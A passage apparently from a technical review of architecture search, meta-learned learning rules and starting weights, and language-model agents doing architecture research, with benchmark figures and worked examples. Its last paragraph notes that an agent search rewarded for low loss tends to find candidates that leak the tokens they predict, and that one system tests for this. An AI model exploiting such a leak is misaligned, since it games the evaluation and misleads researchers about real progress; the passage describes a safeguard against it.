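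The winning cell relies heavily on separable convolutions. An ordinary 3×3 convolution from 256 channels to 256 channels (a channel is one map of features across the image) has about 590,000 weights, because it detects patterns across space and across channels at once. A separable one filters each channel on its own and then mixes the channels at each pixel, which takes about 68,000 weights. This builds in the assumption that spatial patterns and cross-channel patterns can be handled separately. The cell also worked well on ImageNet, a far larger image collection than the one used for the search. With new weights trained from scratch on ImageNet, the biggest NASNet reached 82.7% accuracy with 28% less computation per image than the previous best model.

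On CIFAR-10 the evidence for the wiring is weaker. Without cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, a NASNet with 27.6 million weights had an error of 2.97%, compared with 2.86% for a hand-designed network of similar size. With cutout, the NASNet had the lower error, 2.40% compared with 2.56%. For the small NASNet, cutout alone lowered the error from 3.41% to 2.65%. Cutout is itself an inductive bias, designed by hand, and it lowered the error more than most changes of architecture in these comparisons.

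The main results of both searches are higher accuracy or less compute per image with the full training set, so they do not show whether the new networks would need fewer training images.

### Networks that work without weight training

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, searched for architectures that solve a task before any weight training. The search changes a network's connections and each neuron's activation function. To evaluate a network, it gives every connection the same weight, tries several random values for that weight, and scores the network on its average performance. An architecture therefore scores well only if it works at almost any value.

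The resulting networks could perform several simple control tasks. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that they classified MNIST handwritten digits with about 92% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It also notes that Gaier and Ha's method failed when every connection had its own random weight. A plausible reason is that with a single shared weight, the wiring determines how much each input counts relative to the others, and separate random weights disrupt those proportions.

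This is about as strong as an inductive bias can get, because the finished network needs no examples to set its weights. But the search scored its candidates on the task they were meant to solve, so it used data in the outer loop instead of the inner one. We can't claim a data saving without counting the examples or environment steps used by the whole search. Wiring also may not be the easiest place to store such knowledge. *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) kept random weights fixed in a fully connected network and evolved the individual neurons. Its results suggest that this is easier than evolving the connections.

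### Learning algorithms from basic mathematics

Most searches choose among parts that people already know to be useful. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to do without them in *AutoML-Zero*. Each candidate is a short program with three functions, which set up the memory, make a prediction, and learn from the correct answer. The programs use 65 operations of roughly high-school level, such as addition, multiplication and sine. Evolution starts from empty programs, copies the better ones, and makes random changes to the copies.

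On artificial data, the search rediscovered a two-layer neural network and the gradient calculation that trains it. The researchers then searched for programs that tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy on the final test, compared with 82.2% for a tuned two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear model. It also beat the two-layer network on three other image datasets. The program added noise to its inputs, multiplied pairs of features, rescaled its gradients to a fixed length, and predicted with the sum of all the weights it had held during training.

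The experiment most relevant to sample efficiency started from a working neural network and varied the amount of training data. With only 80 examples, repeated for 100 epochs, 8 of 30 searches added random noise inside the network, just before a step that sets negative values to zero, compared with none of 30 searches with 800 examples. If the amount of data made no difference, all eight cases would fall in the 80-example group about once in 440 times. Like dropout, the noise changes the network's internal values on every pass, so training favours solutions that still work when those values change slightly over solutions that depend on the exact values for 80 images.

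The search thus found a known remedy for scarce data when data were scarce, but not otherwise. This is good evidence that a search can adapt a learner's bias to the amount of data. However, 22 of the 30 searches did not find the noise, and Real and colleagues did not measure how much it reduces the number of examples needed. When they instead cut the number of epochs from 100 to 10, all 30 searches found a shrinking learning rate, compared with 3 of 30 in the longer runs. Limiting training time therefore affected the search results much more reliably than limiting the number of examples.

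### Searches over the Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) searched for a better translation network among about 10¹¹⁵ designs, starting from copies of the Transformer. The winning design keeps the upper part of each Transformer block almost unchanged. In the lower part, it adds parallel branches and wide separable convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours. It also uses gated linear units, in which one set of values controls how much of another set gets through, and the Swish function, which multiplies a number by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the number increases.

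With 7 million weights each, the Evolved Transformer scored 0.7 points higher than the Transformer on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. With more than 200 million weights, the difference was 0.2 points. The Evolved Transformer also matched the quality of the big Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights. Both designs learned from the same 4.5 million sentence pairs, so the paper shows that the Evolved Transformer can translate better or use fewer weights, but not that it needs less data.

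*Primer* (So et al., 2021) comes closest to measuring a saving in data. It searched over the basic operations of a Transformer program and gave every candidate the same limit on training time, so a change that doubled the time per step but tripled the sample efficiency would count as an improvement. After about 25,000 candidates, two changes accounted for most of the gain.

Among other changes, Primer squares the output of the ReLU that a Transformer applies between two layers of weights. A ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Squaring its output lets the network multiply features together without extra weights, somewhat as a gated linear unit does. The paper shows that the change works, but the reason remains a conjecture.

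Primer's other change is a short convolution inside attention. An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and averages their values, giving better matches more weight. Before this comparison, Primer blends each vector with the corresponding vectors of the two preceding tokens. The key for "York" can then include information about "New", so a later token's query can match the pair in one step. A plain Transformer can learn to do this too, but it has to use part of an attention layer to do so. The convolution builds in the assumption that neighbouring tokens are related.

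One of the paper's larger comparisons trained models with 537 million weights on C4, a collection of web text, at about a million tokens per step:

| Perplexity reached | Original T5 Transformer | Strengthened Transformer | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 1,000,000 steps | 251,000 steps | 207,000 steps |
| 12.69 | not reached | 1,000,000 steps | 480,000 steps |

Primer processed 4.8 times fewer tokens than the original Transformer but used 4.2 times less compute, because each of its steps takes about 10% longer. The strengthened Transformer, which already has better normalisation and a gated unit with Swish, is the fairer baseline for today's models. Compared with it, Primer processed only 1.2 times fewer tokens at the easier target and 2.1 times fewer at the harder one.

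These are tokens processed, not distinct text. C4 holds roughly 156 billion tokens, so even the run of 207,000 steps processed more tokens than C4 contains. The experiment did not test whether Primer could learn as well from a smaller collection. The multiplier also depends on the length of the baseline run. So and colleagues point out that, at a fixed model size, training the baseline for too long inflates the multiplier because the baseline's curve flattens. When they chose the best model size for each budget, the curves of the different architectures were roughly parallel, which means the compute multiplier was roughly constant.

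Few of the complete designs from these searches are still in use in 2026, but several of their parts are. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 language models and the NanoGPT speedrun use squared ReLU. The recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 and Olmo Hybrid apply short convolutions to queries, keys and values, although those layers descend mainly from work on recurrent networks. Gated units with Swish are standard in open-weight language models. An automated search in 2017 made Swish popular, but other researchers had already proposed the same function by hand, and a person, rather than a search, combined it with the gate. The leading closed models may use any of these parts, but their developers do not publish the designs.

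### Searches for few-example learning

An architecture search selects directly for sample efficiency if it scores candidates on how well they learn from a handful of examples. *M-NAS* (2020) did this by combining architecture search with meta-learning. A controller uses the examples of a new task to generate an architecture for it. The network then starts from meta-learned weights and adapts in a few training steps, as in MAML. In *Meta-Learning of Neural Architectures for Few-Shot Learning* (2020), Elsken and colleagues trained one starting architecture together with its starting weights and adjusted both on each new task.

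Both papers report higher accuracy than methods with a fixed architecture. The usual test has five classes of images with one or five labelled examples each, so the gain is in accuracy at a fixed amount of data. MAML's results give a rough way to convert accuracy into an amount of data. On a standard test of this kind, its accuracy was about 49% with one example per class and 63% with five, or about 6 points per doubling of the data. At that rate, an architecture that raised accuracy by 3 points would help about as much as having 1.4 times as many labelled images.

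That would reduce the data needed to adapt, after meta-training on tens of thousands of images from other classes. Any reduction is also hard to attribute to the architecture alone, because the starting weights were trained along with it. Later work turned partly to making the search faster. *Rapid Neural Architecture Search by Learning to Generate Graphs from Datasets* (2021) trains a generator that proposes an architecture for a new dataset within about a minute, but this does not by itself reduce the number of examples the resulting network needs.

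### Did the search find the bias?

A good search result could be due more to the search space than to the search. If people have filled the space with good designs, almost any network in it will perform well. Comparing the winner with randomly drawn networks can separate the two effects. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling, which draws one architecture and keeps it, from random search, which tests many and keeps the best. The performance of a single random draw reflects the bias that people built into the space. The winner's lead over that draw measures the gain from testing candidates, and its lead over a random search using the same amount of compute measures the gain from the search strategy.

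In the cell-based searches, the search strategy added little. Zoph and colleagues reported that random search was only slightly worse than their controller in the NASNet space. Li and Talwalkar compared random search with DARTS, a leading method that starts with a blend of all the options and uses gradients to shift it towards the best ones. Both methods saved time by sharing one set of weights among all candidates. On Penn Treebank, random search reached a perplexity of 55.5 and DARTS 55.7. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error of 2.85% and DARTS 2.76%. The text result was partly luck, since a second random search reached only 56.5, but the differences were still far smaller than earlier papers had suggested. This was mainly because those papers had tested only one to 24 random candidates, while random search without shared weights could test hundreds in the time DARTS took.

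*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) compared three well-known search methods with a weaker baseline, a single architecture drawn at random and fully trained, repeated with ten seeds. On Penn Treebank, the random architectures had an average perplexity of 60.1, while the search methods averaged between 59.9 and 62.0. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat the random architectures, but by less than half a percentage point.

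Search methods may do little better than random selection because nearly every network in the search space is good, or because the methods are bad at finding the better ones. Yu and colleagues found evidence for both. In a benchmark of 423,624 small image networks with known accuracies, the best network reached 95.1%, but none of the three methods tested got beyond 93.3% in ten runs. The shortfall was due to weight sharing, which ranked candidates in an order almost unrelated to their true one. When two of the methods used the true accuracies instead, their probabilities of beating a random network rose from 0.62 to 0.92 and from 0.07 to 0.90.

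Random search falls short of the best network on the same benchmark. White and colleagues note that the best of *k* random networks lies, on average, in the top 100/*k* percent of the space. With 2,000 networks, that is the top 0.05%, or about the best 200. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) measured test accuracies, averaged over several training runs, of 93.66% for random search with 2,000 networks and 94.18% for the best network. The gap of about half a point is modest, but as large as many of the gains that papers on new search methods report.

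A search can also favour an inductive bias that may not improve generalisation. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2019) found that popular methods tend to pick wide, shallow cells. These cells train quickly, so they score well during a short search, but they do not necessarily classify new images more accurately than other cells from the same search space.

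### Larger spaces and simpler building blocks

If good results come from a carefully prepared search space, the search should matter more when the space is less prepared. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested this on ImageNet in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, using TuNAS, a search method that shares weights more carefully. In three spaces of increasing size, they compared TuNAS with random networks, limited to those about as fast as the networks TuNAS was searching for. Testing 20 random networks took about as much compute as one run of TuNAS.

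| Designs in the space | One random network | Best of 20 | TuNAS | Earlier reference design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 74.1% | 75.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| 10²⁸ | 72.1% | 74.4% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| 10⁴³ | 71.7% | 74.1% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

TuNAS's lead over random search grew from 0.9 to 2.5 points as the search space got larger. In the smallest space, people had set the width of every layer, guided by an earlier search that used more compute. In the larger spaces, TuNAS found the widths itself. This counters the claim that search methods do no better than random search, although *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes random search as often matching or beating structured methods on a fixed budget. The best architectures TuNAS found were hardly more accurate than the reference designs, so the search had mostly recovered an already known bias.

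Search spaces built from basic mathematics provide stronger evidence that good learners are not just lucky draws from a space full of good options, because almost no programs in them work. In *AutoML-Zero*, only about one random program in 10⁷ could match a simple hand-written method for fitting a straight-line relationship, even after the researchers had removed unneeded operations and fixed the program's length. For data that needed a neural network, random search found nothing, while evolution succeeded. In the Primer space, 78% of random programs as long as a Transformer broke down numerically within five minutes of training.

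People still shaped these searches in other ways. *AutoML-Zero* fixed in advance the division of programs into setup, prediction and learning, and its programs handle one example at a time. As Real and colleagues acknowledge, this rules out techniques that work on batches, and the search space cannot express convolution either. Convolution is the best-known data-saving bias for images. The search mostly found techniques that researchers already used, and the experiment with 80 examples began with a complete neural network.

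Primer depended even more on its starting point. Its search began with copies of the Transformer because searching from random programs was infeasible. People then tested the winner's changes one by one and kept the two that helped most reliably. Some of the other changes made no difference, and one generally hurt performance. When So and colleagues ran the Evolved Transformer search from random designs, the best networks had an average perplexity of 5.23, worse than the unmodified Transformer's 4.75. The same search reached 4.50 when it started from the Transformer. The Primer and Evolved Transformer searches both improved on attention, which people had invented and included in the starting design.

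## Learning rules and starting weights found by meta-learning

The searches in the previous section mostly changed a network's wiring. Meta-learning can also change its starting weights, the rule that adjusts them, and how a network with fixed weights responds to new experience. Each of these changes can reduce the data needed for a new task, provided the outer loop trained on similar enough tasks.

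### Starting weights

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced MAML, the method for meta-learning starting weights, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. On each task *i*, the inner loop takes an ordinary training step from the starting weights θ:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop then moves θ in the direction that lowers the sum of the losses *L*ᵢ with the adapted weights θᵢ′:

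$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, and α and β are the step sizes of the inner and outer loops.

Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and there are two tasks. Task A has a loss of θ², which is lowest at 0. Task B has a loss of 4(θ − 10)², which is lowest at 10 and rises four times as steeply. With a step size of α = 0.1, one gradient step on task A covers 20% of the distance to its best weight, and one on task B covers 80%.

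| Starting weight | Total loss before | After a step on A | After a step on B | Total loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (pretraining) | 80 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 41.6 |
| 2 (MAML) | 260 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 12.8 |

Ordinary pretraining minimises the loss before adaptation, which gives a starting weight of 8 because errors on task B raise the loss more than errors on the other task. MAML gives a starting weight of 2, from which one step ends 1.6 away from the best weight for either task. Compared with the pretrained weight, MAML's starting weight has more than three times the loss before adaptation and less than a third of the loss afterwards.

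The outer step takes a lot of computation because it needs the gradient of a calculation that already contains a gradient. A first-order version of MAML takes less because it ignores how the inner step depends on θ. In the example, it would converge to 5, with a total loss of 20 after adaptation. In an image test by Finn and colleagues, it was almost as accurate as full MAML (48.1% compared with 48.7%) and made the computation about a third faster. They suggest accuracy fell so little partly because common networks are nearly linear over short distances, so their gradients change little during a step.

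Another test of MAML used sine waves of random height and phase, with each wave as a separate task. A network pretrained on all the waves had been given contradictory outputs for the same input, and it could not adapt to a new wave from a handful of points. The MAML network could adapt from five points. Even when all five lay in one half of the range, it drew the other half of the wave correctly. Its starting weights held an inductive bias toward periodic curves, learned from the earlier waves.

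On the five-class image test, MAML with one labelled image per class was almost as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning with five, which reached 49.8%. Interpolating between fine-tuning's results for one and five images gives a rough data multiplier of about 4.6. The multiplier falls to about 3.4 against a simpler baseline that gives each new image the label of the most similar labelled image. Both multipliers count only images of the new classes.

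In reinforcement learning, Finn and colleagues trained simulated robots to run at a new speed or in a new direction. On most of these tasks, each training update used 4,000 environment steps, and MAML performed well after two or three updates. Starting weights from ordinary pretraining were sometimes worse than random ones.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models with up to 3 billion weights in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Their model keeps training on the text it is reading, taking one step about every 1,000 tokens, and the outer loop searches for starting weights that make this training effective. In a toy version without attention layers, continued training barely helped a model with ordinary starting weights, but a model with meta-learned starting weights predicted text almost as well as one with full attention.

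For a model with 760 million weights, the method lowered the loss from 2.827 to 2.805. In the earlier worked example, a reduction of 0.01 was worth about 8% more data, so at that rate this one is worth nearly 20% more. But training took 3.4 times as long with texts of 8,000 tokens. The method is also bad at recalling details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a text of 128,000 tokens, their largest model retrieved it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

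### Cellular automata before text

Good starting weights for a language model can come from training on data other than language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models first on grids generated by neural cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the states of its neighbours, as in Conway's Game of Life. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network computes the changes.

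Lee and colleagues use grids of 12×12 cells with ten possible states. For each sequence, they draw new random weights for the small network that sets the grid's rule, then run the grid. They cut every frame into 2×2 patches and treat each patch as a token, which makes 10,000 possible tokens. The language model learns to predict the next token. Since every sequence follows its own rule, the model can only predict well by inferring the rule from the earlier frames. After 164 million of these tokens, they replace the weights tied to the vocabulary and train the model on text as usual.

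A model with 3 billion weights, trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages, reached the ordinary model's final perplexity with about 37 billion fewer tokens, counting the automaton tokens. This is a data multiplier of 1.6. The model's final perplexity was 6% lower than the ordinary model's. With 1.6 billion weights, the data multiplier was 1.3. Each model has the same architecture as the ordinary model it was compared with, so the data multiplier is also the compute multiplier.

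The automata also worked better than text as a first stage. In a comparison on web text, Lee and colleagues first trained another model on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, about ten times the amount of automata data. The model that started with automata still learned 1.4 times faster. The researchers suggest that early in training, a model picks up mostly shallow patterns from text, such as which words often occur together, whereas the automata offer no such shortcuts.

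Their follow-up experiments fit this explanation. Resetting the attention weights after the automaton stage reduced the benefit most, while resetting some other weights helped on web text. After the automaton stage, the network also had 22 times as many attention heads that look for earlier occurrences of the current pattern as a random network. Such heads help a model continue a pattern it has seen once.

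The comparison is fairly strong because Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method. However, the effect on reasoning was small. The share of GSM8K school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The largest language models train on trillions of tokens, and these runs don't show whether a better start still matters after that much training.

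The automaton stage is pretraining by the definition of Hospedales and colleagues, because no outer loop scored how fast the model would later learn text. But each sequence is also a small task that the model learns to solve without changing its weights.

### Learning without changing weights

In recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, a network with memory performs many tasks. *Introducing neuromodulation in deep neural networks to learn adaptive behaviours* defines this setting formally. At the start of each episode, the program draws a task from a distribution. The agent is not told which task it has and must infer it from the states, actions and rewards so far. The network therefore takes its last action and reward as inputs along with the current observation.

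The outer loop adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over whole episodes. Trying an unfamiliar option early can raise that total even if it lowers the reward at first, so training favours useful exploration. After training, the network adapts through its memory alone, like the agent from DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team.

Sandbrink and Summerfield note a formal link between this kind of training and Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a probability for each possible task and updates it with every observation. The link is easiest to see for prediction. If a network sees data *x*₁ to *x*ₜ from an unknown task *k*, the prediction with the lowest average loss over the training tasks is

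$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \sum_k p(x_{t+1} \mid k)\; p(k \mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

The last factor is the probability of task *k* given the data so far. Before any data arrive, it equals task *k*'s share of the training mixture, which is the prior. Lowering the loss pushes the network towards this formula, so nobody has to program it in.

Suppose a network learns to predict coin flips, and half the coins in training land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. After one head, the best estimate of the probability of another is 82%, and after two heads it is 89%. A learner that considers every degree of bias equally likely would estimate 67% after one head and would need seven heads in a row to reach 89%. Meta-training therefore has a data multiplier of 3.5 at that level, because it reaches the same estimate with two flips instead of seven.

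The same prior is harmful when the coin is fair, because the network has no hypothesis under which heads and tails are equally likely. After 100 flips, it would still give one side a probability of at least 89%, unless exactly 50 flips were heads, which happens 8% of the time. The learner with the even prior would give each side a probability close to 50%.

A real network only approximates the best prediction. Sandbrink and Summerfield describe a game in which the agent either watches which option pays out or bets without seeing the result. The game sometimes swaps the agent's choice at random, and watching becomes less useful as swaps become more frequent. Ordinary meta-trained networks failed to adapt to the rate of swaps, but they succeeded once they also had to predict how much control they had.

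The same explanation applies to in-context learning in language models. Training text covers many subjects and formats, so a model predicts the next token better if it can infer the kind of document from earlier tokens. A prompt with a few worked examples relies on this ability. TabPFN uses examples from a table in the same way.

### Learned Policy Gradient

Unlike a learner inside a network's activations, an explicit update rule can be moved to another network if it uses only quantities that every agent has. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) presents such a rule, called Learned Policy Gradient, which was found by meta-learning.

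Most hand-designed rules make the agent learn a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state, and use it to judge actions. Learned Policy Gradient prescribes no value function. The agent outputs a probability for each action and a vector *y* of 30 numbers that has no meaning at first. The rule is an LSTM that goes backwards over the last 20 steps. For each step, its inputs are:

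- the reward, and whether the episode ended
- the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count
- the probability the agent had given to the action it took
- the vector *y* before and after the action

The rule outputs a number π̂ and a target ŷ. The agent then changes its weights θ in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{\pi}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)\right].$$

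If π̂ is positive, the first term makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. The second term moves the agent's vector towards the target. *D*_KL measures how far apart the two are, and α_y sets the weight of the second term. The rule does not take the screen image or the name of the action as input, so it works for games with any display and any set of controls.

To train the rule, the program has many agents use it to learn in different environments. After a few updates, it measures how much reward the agents earn. Every update is an ordinary calculation, so the program can work backward through the updates to find how a small change in the rule would have changed the agents' weights and therefore their reward. It then adjusts the rule to increase the reward. MAML adjusts starting weights in the same way. Working backward uses a lot of memory, so it covers only a few updates at a time.

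The vector *y* came to work like a value function. Oh and colleagues could recover the expected future reward from it almost as accurately as from a standard method, along with rewards over shorter horizons, which the standard method's single number does not capture. When they gave the agents a hand-designed value function and let the outer loop find only the rest of the rule, the agents did much worse on the training environments.

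The rule was trained only in toy worlds: small grids with objects to collect, and chains of states in which the first action decides the final reward. In most of these, it beat A2C, a standard hand-designed rule. Agents using it then reached a superhuman level on 14 Atari games, although it had not been trained on anything so complex. Overall it did worse than A2C on Atari, so it didn't reduce the data needed there.

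### DiscoRL

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025; described on their project page, *disco rl*) applies the same approach on a larger scale. The rule is again a neural network. It takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and computes targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent's weights are then adjusted to bring its outputs closer to these targets. The released version also has a memory that lasts throughout the agent's training.

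This time the outer loop used complex games from the start. Oh and colleagues first used 57 Atari games to find a rule, Disco57, which worked without further changes on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to find Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that the rules improved as the training environments grew in number and variety.

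The standard Atari evaluation gives each agent 200 million steps, at least 500 times the budget of the Atari 100k benchmark, so a high score is weak evidence of sample efficiency. Results from smaller experiments by other researchers are mixed. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained agents for 4 million steps on six games, and Disco103 beat DQN, a hand-designed rule from the 2010s, on only two. The agents were small and saw the game's memory instead of its screen, so the conditions differed greatly from those in which Disco103 was found.

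*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) compared Disco103 with hand-designed rules on simple tasks. In a nonstop game of catching a bouncing ball, Disco103 earned 94% of the possible reward rate and DQN 77%. In a tracking task, Disco103 earned 73% and DQN 96%. How quickly an agent learns with Disco103 also depends on its learning rate, which people still have to choose. In a larger catching game, an agent with a high rate came close to its final level after about 133,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for a low rate, but its final level was slightly lower (97.4% compared with 99.5%).

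One apparent advantage of Disco103 over DQN came from a difference in how much past experience the two learners stored, which both train on repeatedly. When Luo reversed the controls in the middle of training, Disco103 recovered much faster. With equal storage, DQN was slightly ahead, and its lead grew when Luo emptied the storage at the moment of the switch. DQN had probably been slow because it was still training on experience with the old controls.

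Rankings can also change with the length of training. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train teams of agents that learn together. In a navigation task, MAPPO, a hand-designed rule for teams, was ahead after 131,000 steps, but Disco103 was ahead after a million.

The Disco57 rule reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each of 57 games, or 34.2 billion steps in all. That equals three training runs of 200 million steps on every game, which is not much for discovering a general algorithm. If the rule then halved the data needed for a 200-million-step run, the steps saved would equal those used for discovery after 342 runs. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores (Google's AI processors), or about 123,000 core-hours.

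*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several ways of finding learning rules for reinforcement learning. Neural network rules take many environment steps to find and are almost impossible to interpret, but they scale best to long training and many inputs. Rules proposed by a language model take far fewer steps to find.

### Random games

Human-designed games are limited in number, so computer-generated training environments would help. Gaspard tested this with DiscoRL's method and random starting weights for the learning rule. Each generated game lasts 128 steps. Its state is a list of 32 numbers, and a random neural network computes the next state from the current one and the player's choice among four actions. Half of the reward depends on choosing the same action as a second random network, and the other half on how a third scores the new state.

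Many random games would be trivial or impossible to learn, so Gaspard kept only those in which a variant of DQN could beat any constant action and any simple repeating pattern, and chose 16 of them. The outer loop ran for 225 million steps, less than 1% of what Disco57 used, on eight ordinary graphics processors.

The resulting rule, GREMLIN, beat the untrained rule it started from on all 26 games tested: the 16 training games, four other generated games and six human-designed games. DQN beat GREMLIN on 25 of the 26. The table gives average scores on the human-designed games after 4 million steps. Its last column shows the share of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN that GREMLIN closed.

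| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 | 65% |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 | 62% |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 | 19% |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 | 37% |

Individual agents' scores varied widely around these averages. In Space Invaders, three of the five GREMLIN agents scored almost as well as DQN, while the other two did worse than the untrained rule. GREMLIN also learned more slowly than DQN. On one group of training games, it needed 4 million steps to come within 2% of DQN's final score, which DQN had nearly reached after 500,000 steps. Its data multiplier relative to DQN was therefore about one eighth or less.

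Random games can thus improve a learning rule, but the rule found in Gaspard's experiment needed no fewer samples than one designed by hand. The experiment was a single discovery run with a small budget, so it is weak evidence of what a run with a larger budget would find.

### Learned optimizers

Researchers have also automated the design of optimizers. VeLO, which a Google team published in 2022, is a small neural network that computes weight changes from gradients. Its meta-training used about 4,000 TPU-months on a wide range of small tasks. VeLO needs no learning-rate tuning, but it did poorly on models much larger than those used in its meta-training, and it never became common for large language models.

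Another Google team published the Lion optimizer in 2023. They found it with an evolutionary search over short programs that started from AdamW, then simplified the result by hand. Lion uses gradients only to decide whether each weight should go up or down, and apart from weight decay it changes all weights by the same amount. It needs less memory than AdamW. The team reported up to five times less compute for pretraining an image model. The later comparison of AdamW with ten other optimizers by Wen and colleagues included Lion and found much smaller speedups. Developers of several large open-weight language models have since replaced AdamW with Muon, a hand-designed optimizer.

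### How similar new tasks must be

The refined bound in the previous section shows why the savings depend on the new task. If meta-training raises the prior probability of the right solution from one in a million to one in a thousand, the bound falls by 138 examples at an error of 5%. But the probabilities add up to one, so other solutions must become less likely. A task that needs one of these others takes more examples than before, as with the fair coin.

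GREMLIN's results fit this. It closed 88% to 98% of the gap between random play and DQN on the groups of games it had trained on, and 96% on new games from the same generator. On the human-designed games, it closed 19% to 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. Generated games give a reward at every step and always end after 128 steps. In Acrobot, a human-designed game, the agent must swing a jointed arm back and forth to build momentum before any of its actions improve its reward.

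The training and test tasks do not have to look alike, however. Learned Policy Gradient was trained on toy environments such as grids and then applied to Atari, and it mastered more Atari games when it was trained on more of these environments. Chains with delayed rewards helped especially, probably because they, like many Atari games, require working out which earlier action earned a reward.

Cellular automata look nothing like text, but the best kind of automaton depends on the kind of text being modeled. Lee and colleagues measured the complexity of data by how far gzip could compress it. Web text compresses to between 60% and 70% of its original size, and models of web text gained most from automata whose data compressed to more than 50%. Computer code compresses to 32%, and the best automata for it produced data that compressed to between 30% and 40%.

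Disco103 was discovered using games in which a single agent learns, and teams of learning agents are a harder test. In the cooking game Overcooked, Luo and Li paired trained agents with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 on average and those trained with MAPPO scored 3.0, although the MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partner they had trained with. In a simulation of flocking in the wind, Disco103 did well when its partner learned from their shared experience. When the partner learned from separate experience, the results got steadily worse the more strongly the agents shielded each other from the wind.

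## Architecture research by language-model agents

The searches behind AutoML-Zero and Primer changed programs at random, and most random changes make a program worse or break it. Since 2025, several groups have used a language model to make the changes instead. The model reads the training code, proposes an edit, runs the edited program, and uses the results to choose the next edit. A language model that uses tools in this way is called an agent.

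An agent's search space is the whole training program, including the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and batch size, rather than a list of operations. Its search strategy draws on the papers and public code in its training data, so most of its proposals at least run. It can also use feedback other than a score, such as an error message, to repair a program that crashes, whereas an evolutionary search would discard the program. Performance estimation has changed least, since nearly all of these systems still evaluate candidates with short training runs.

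A search that proposes a particular useful change with probability *p* at each step needs 1/*p* tries on average to find it. For the straight-line task in AutoML-Zero, that meant about 10⁷ random programs. A language model trained on descriptions of a technique may propose it within its first hundred tries. But a model that favours familiar designs is less likely to propose any others, so an agent could be very good at retrieving published inductive biases but poor at discovering new ones.

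### ASI-Arch, autoresearch and their successors

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used agents to search for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention summarizes the earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, so its compute grows in proportion to the length. The system, ASI-Arch, ran 1,773 experiments and produced 105 architectures that Xu and colleagues count as state-of-the-art. The best one improved on DeltaNet, a hand-designed architecture, by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does.

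The gain is smaller than the ratio suggests. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which presents a successor system, puts Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet at 0.34 points, so a gain three times as large is about one point. If scores varied by 0.3 points between seeds, the luckiest of 1,773 equally good architectures would appear to gain about one point by chance, unless somebody retrained it. A gain in points also doesn't measure how much less data an architecture needs to reach the same score.

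The successor began its search with about 150 entries extracted from 100 papers on efficient architectures. It also tests whether a candidate has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. Such a leak lowers the loss without improving the model, so a search that rewards low loss will tend to find it.

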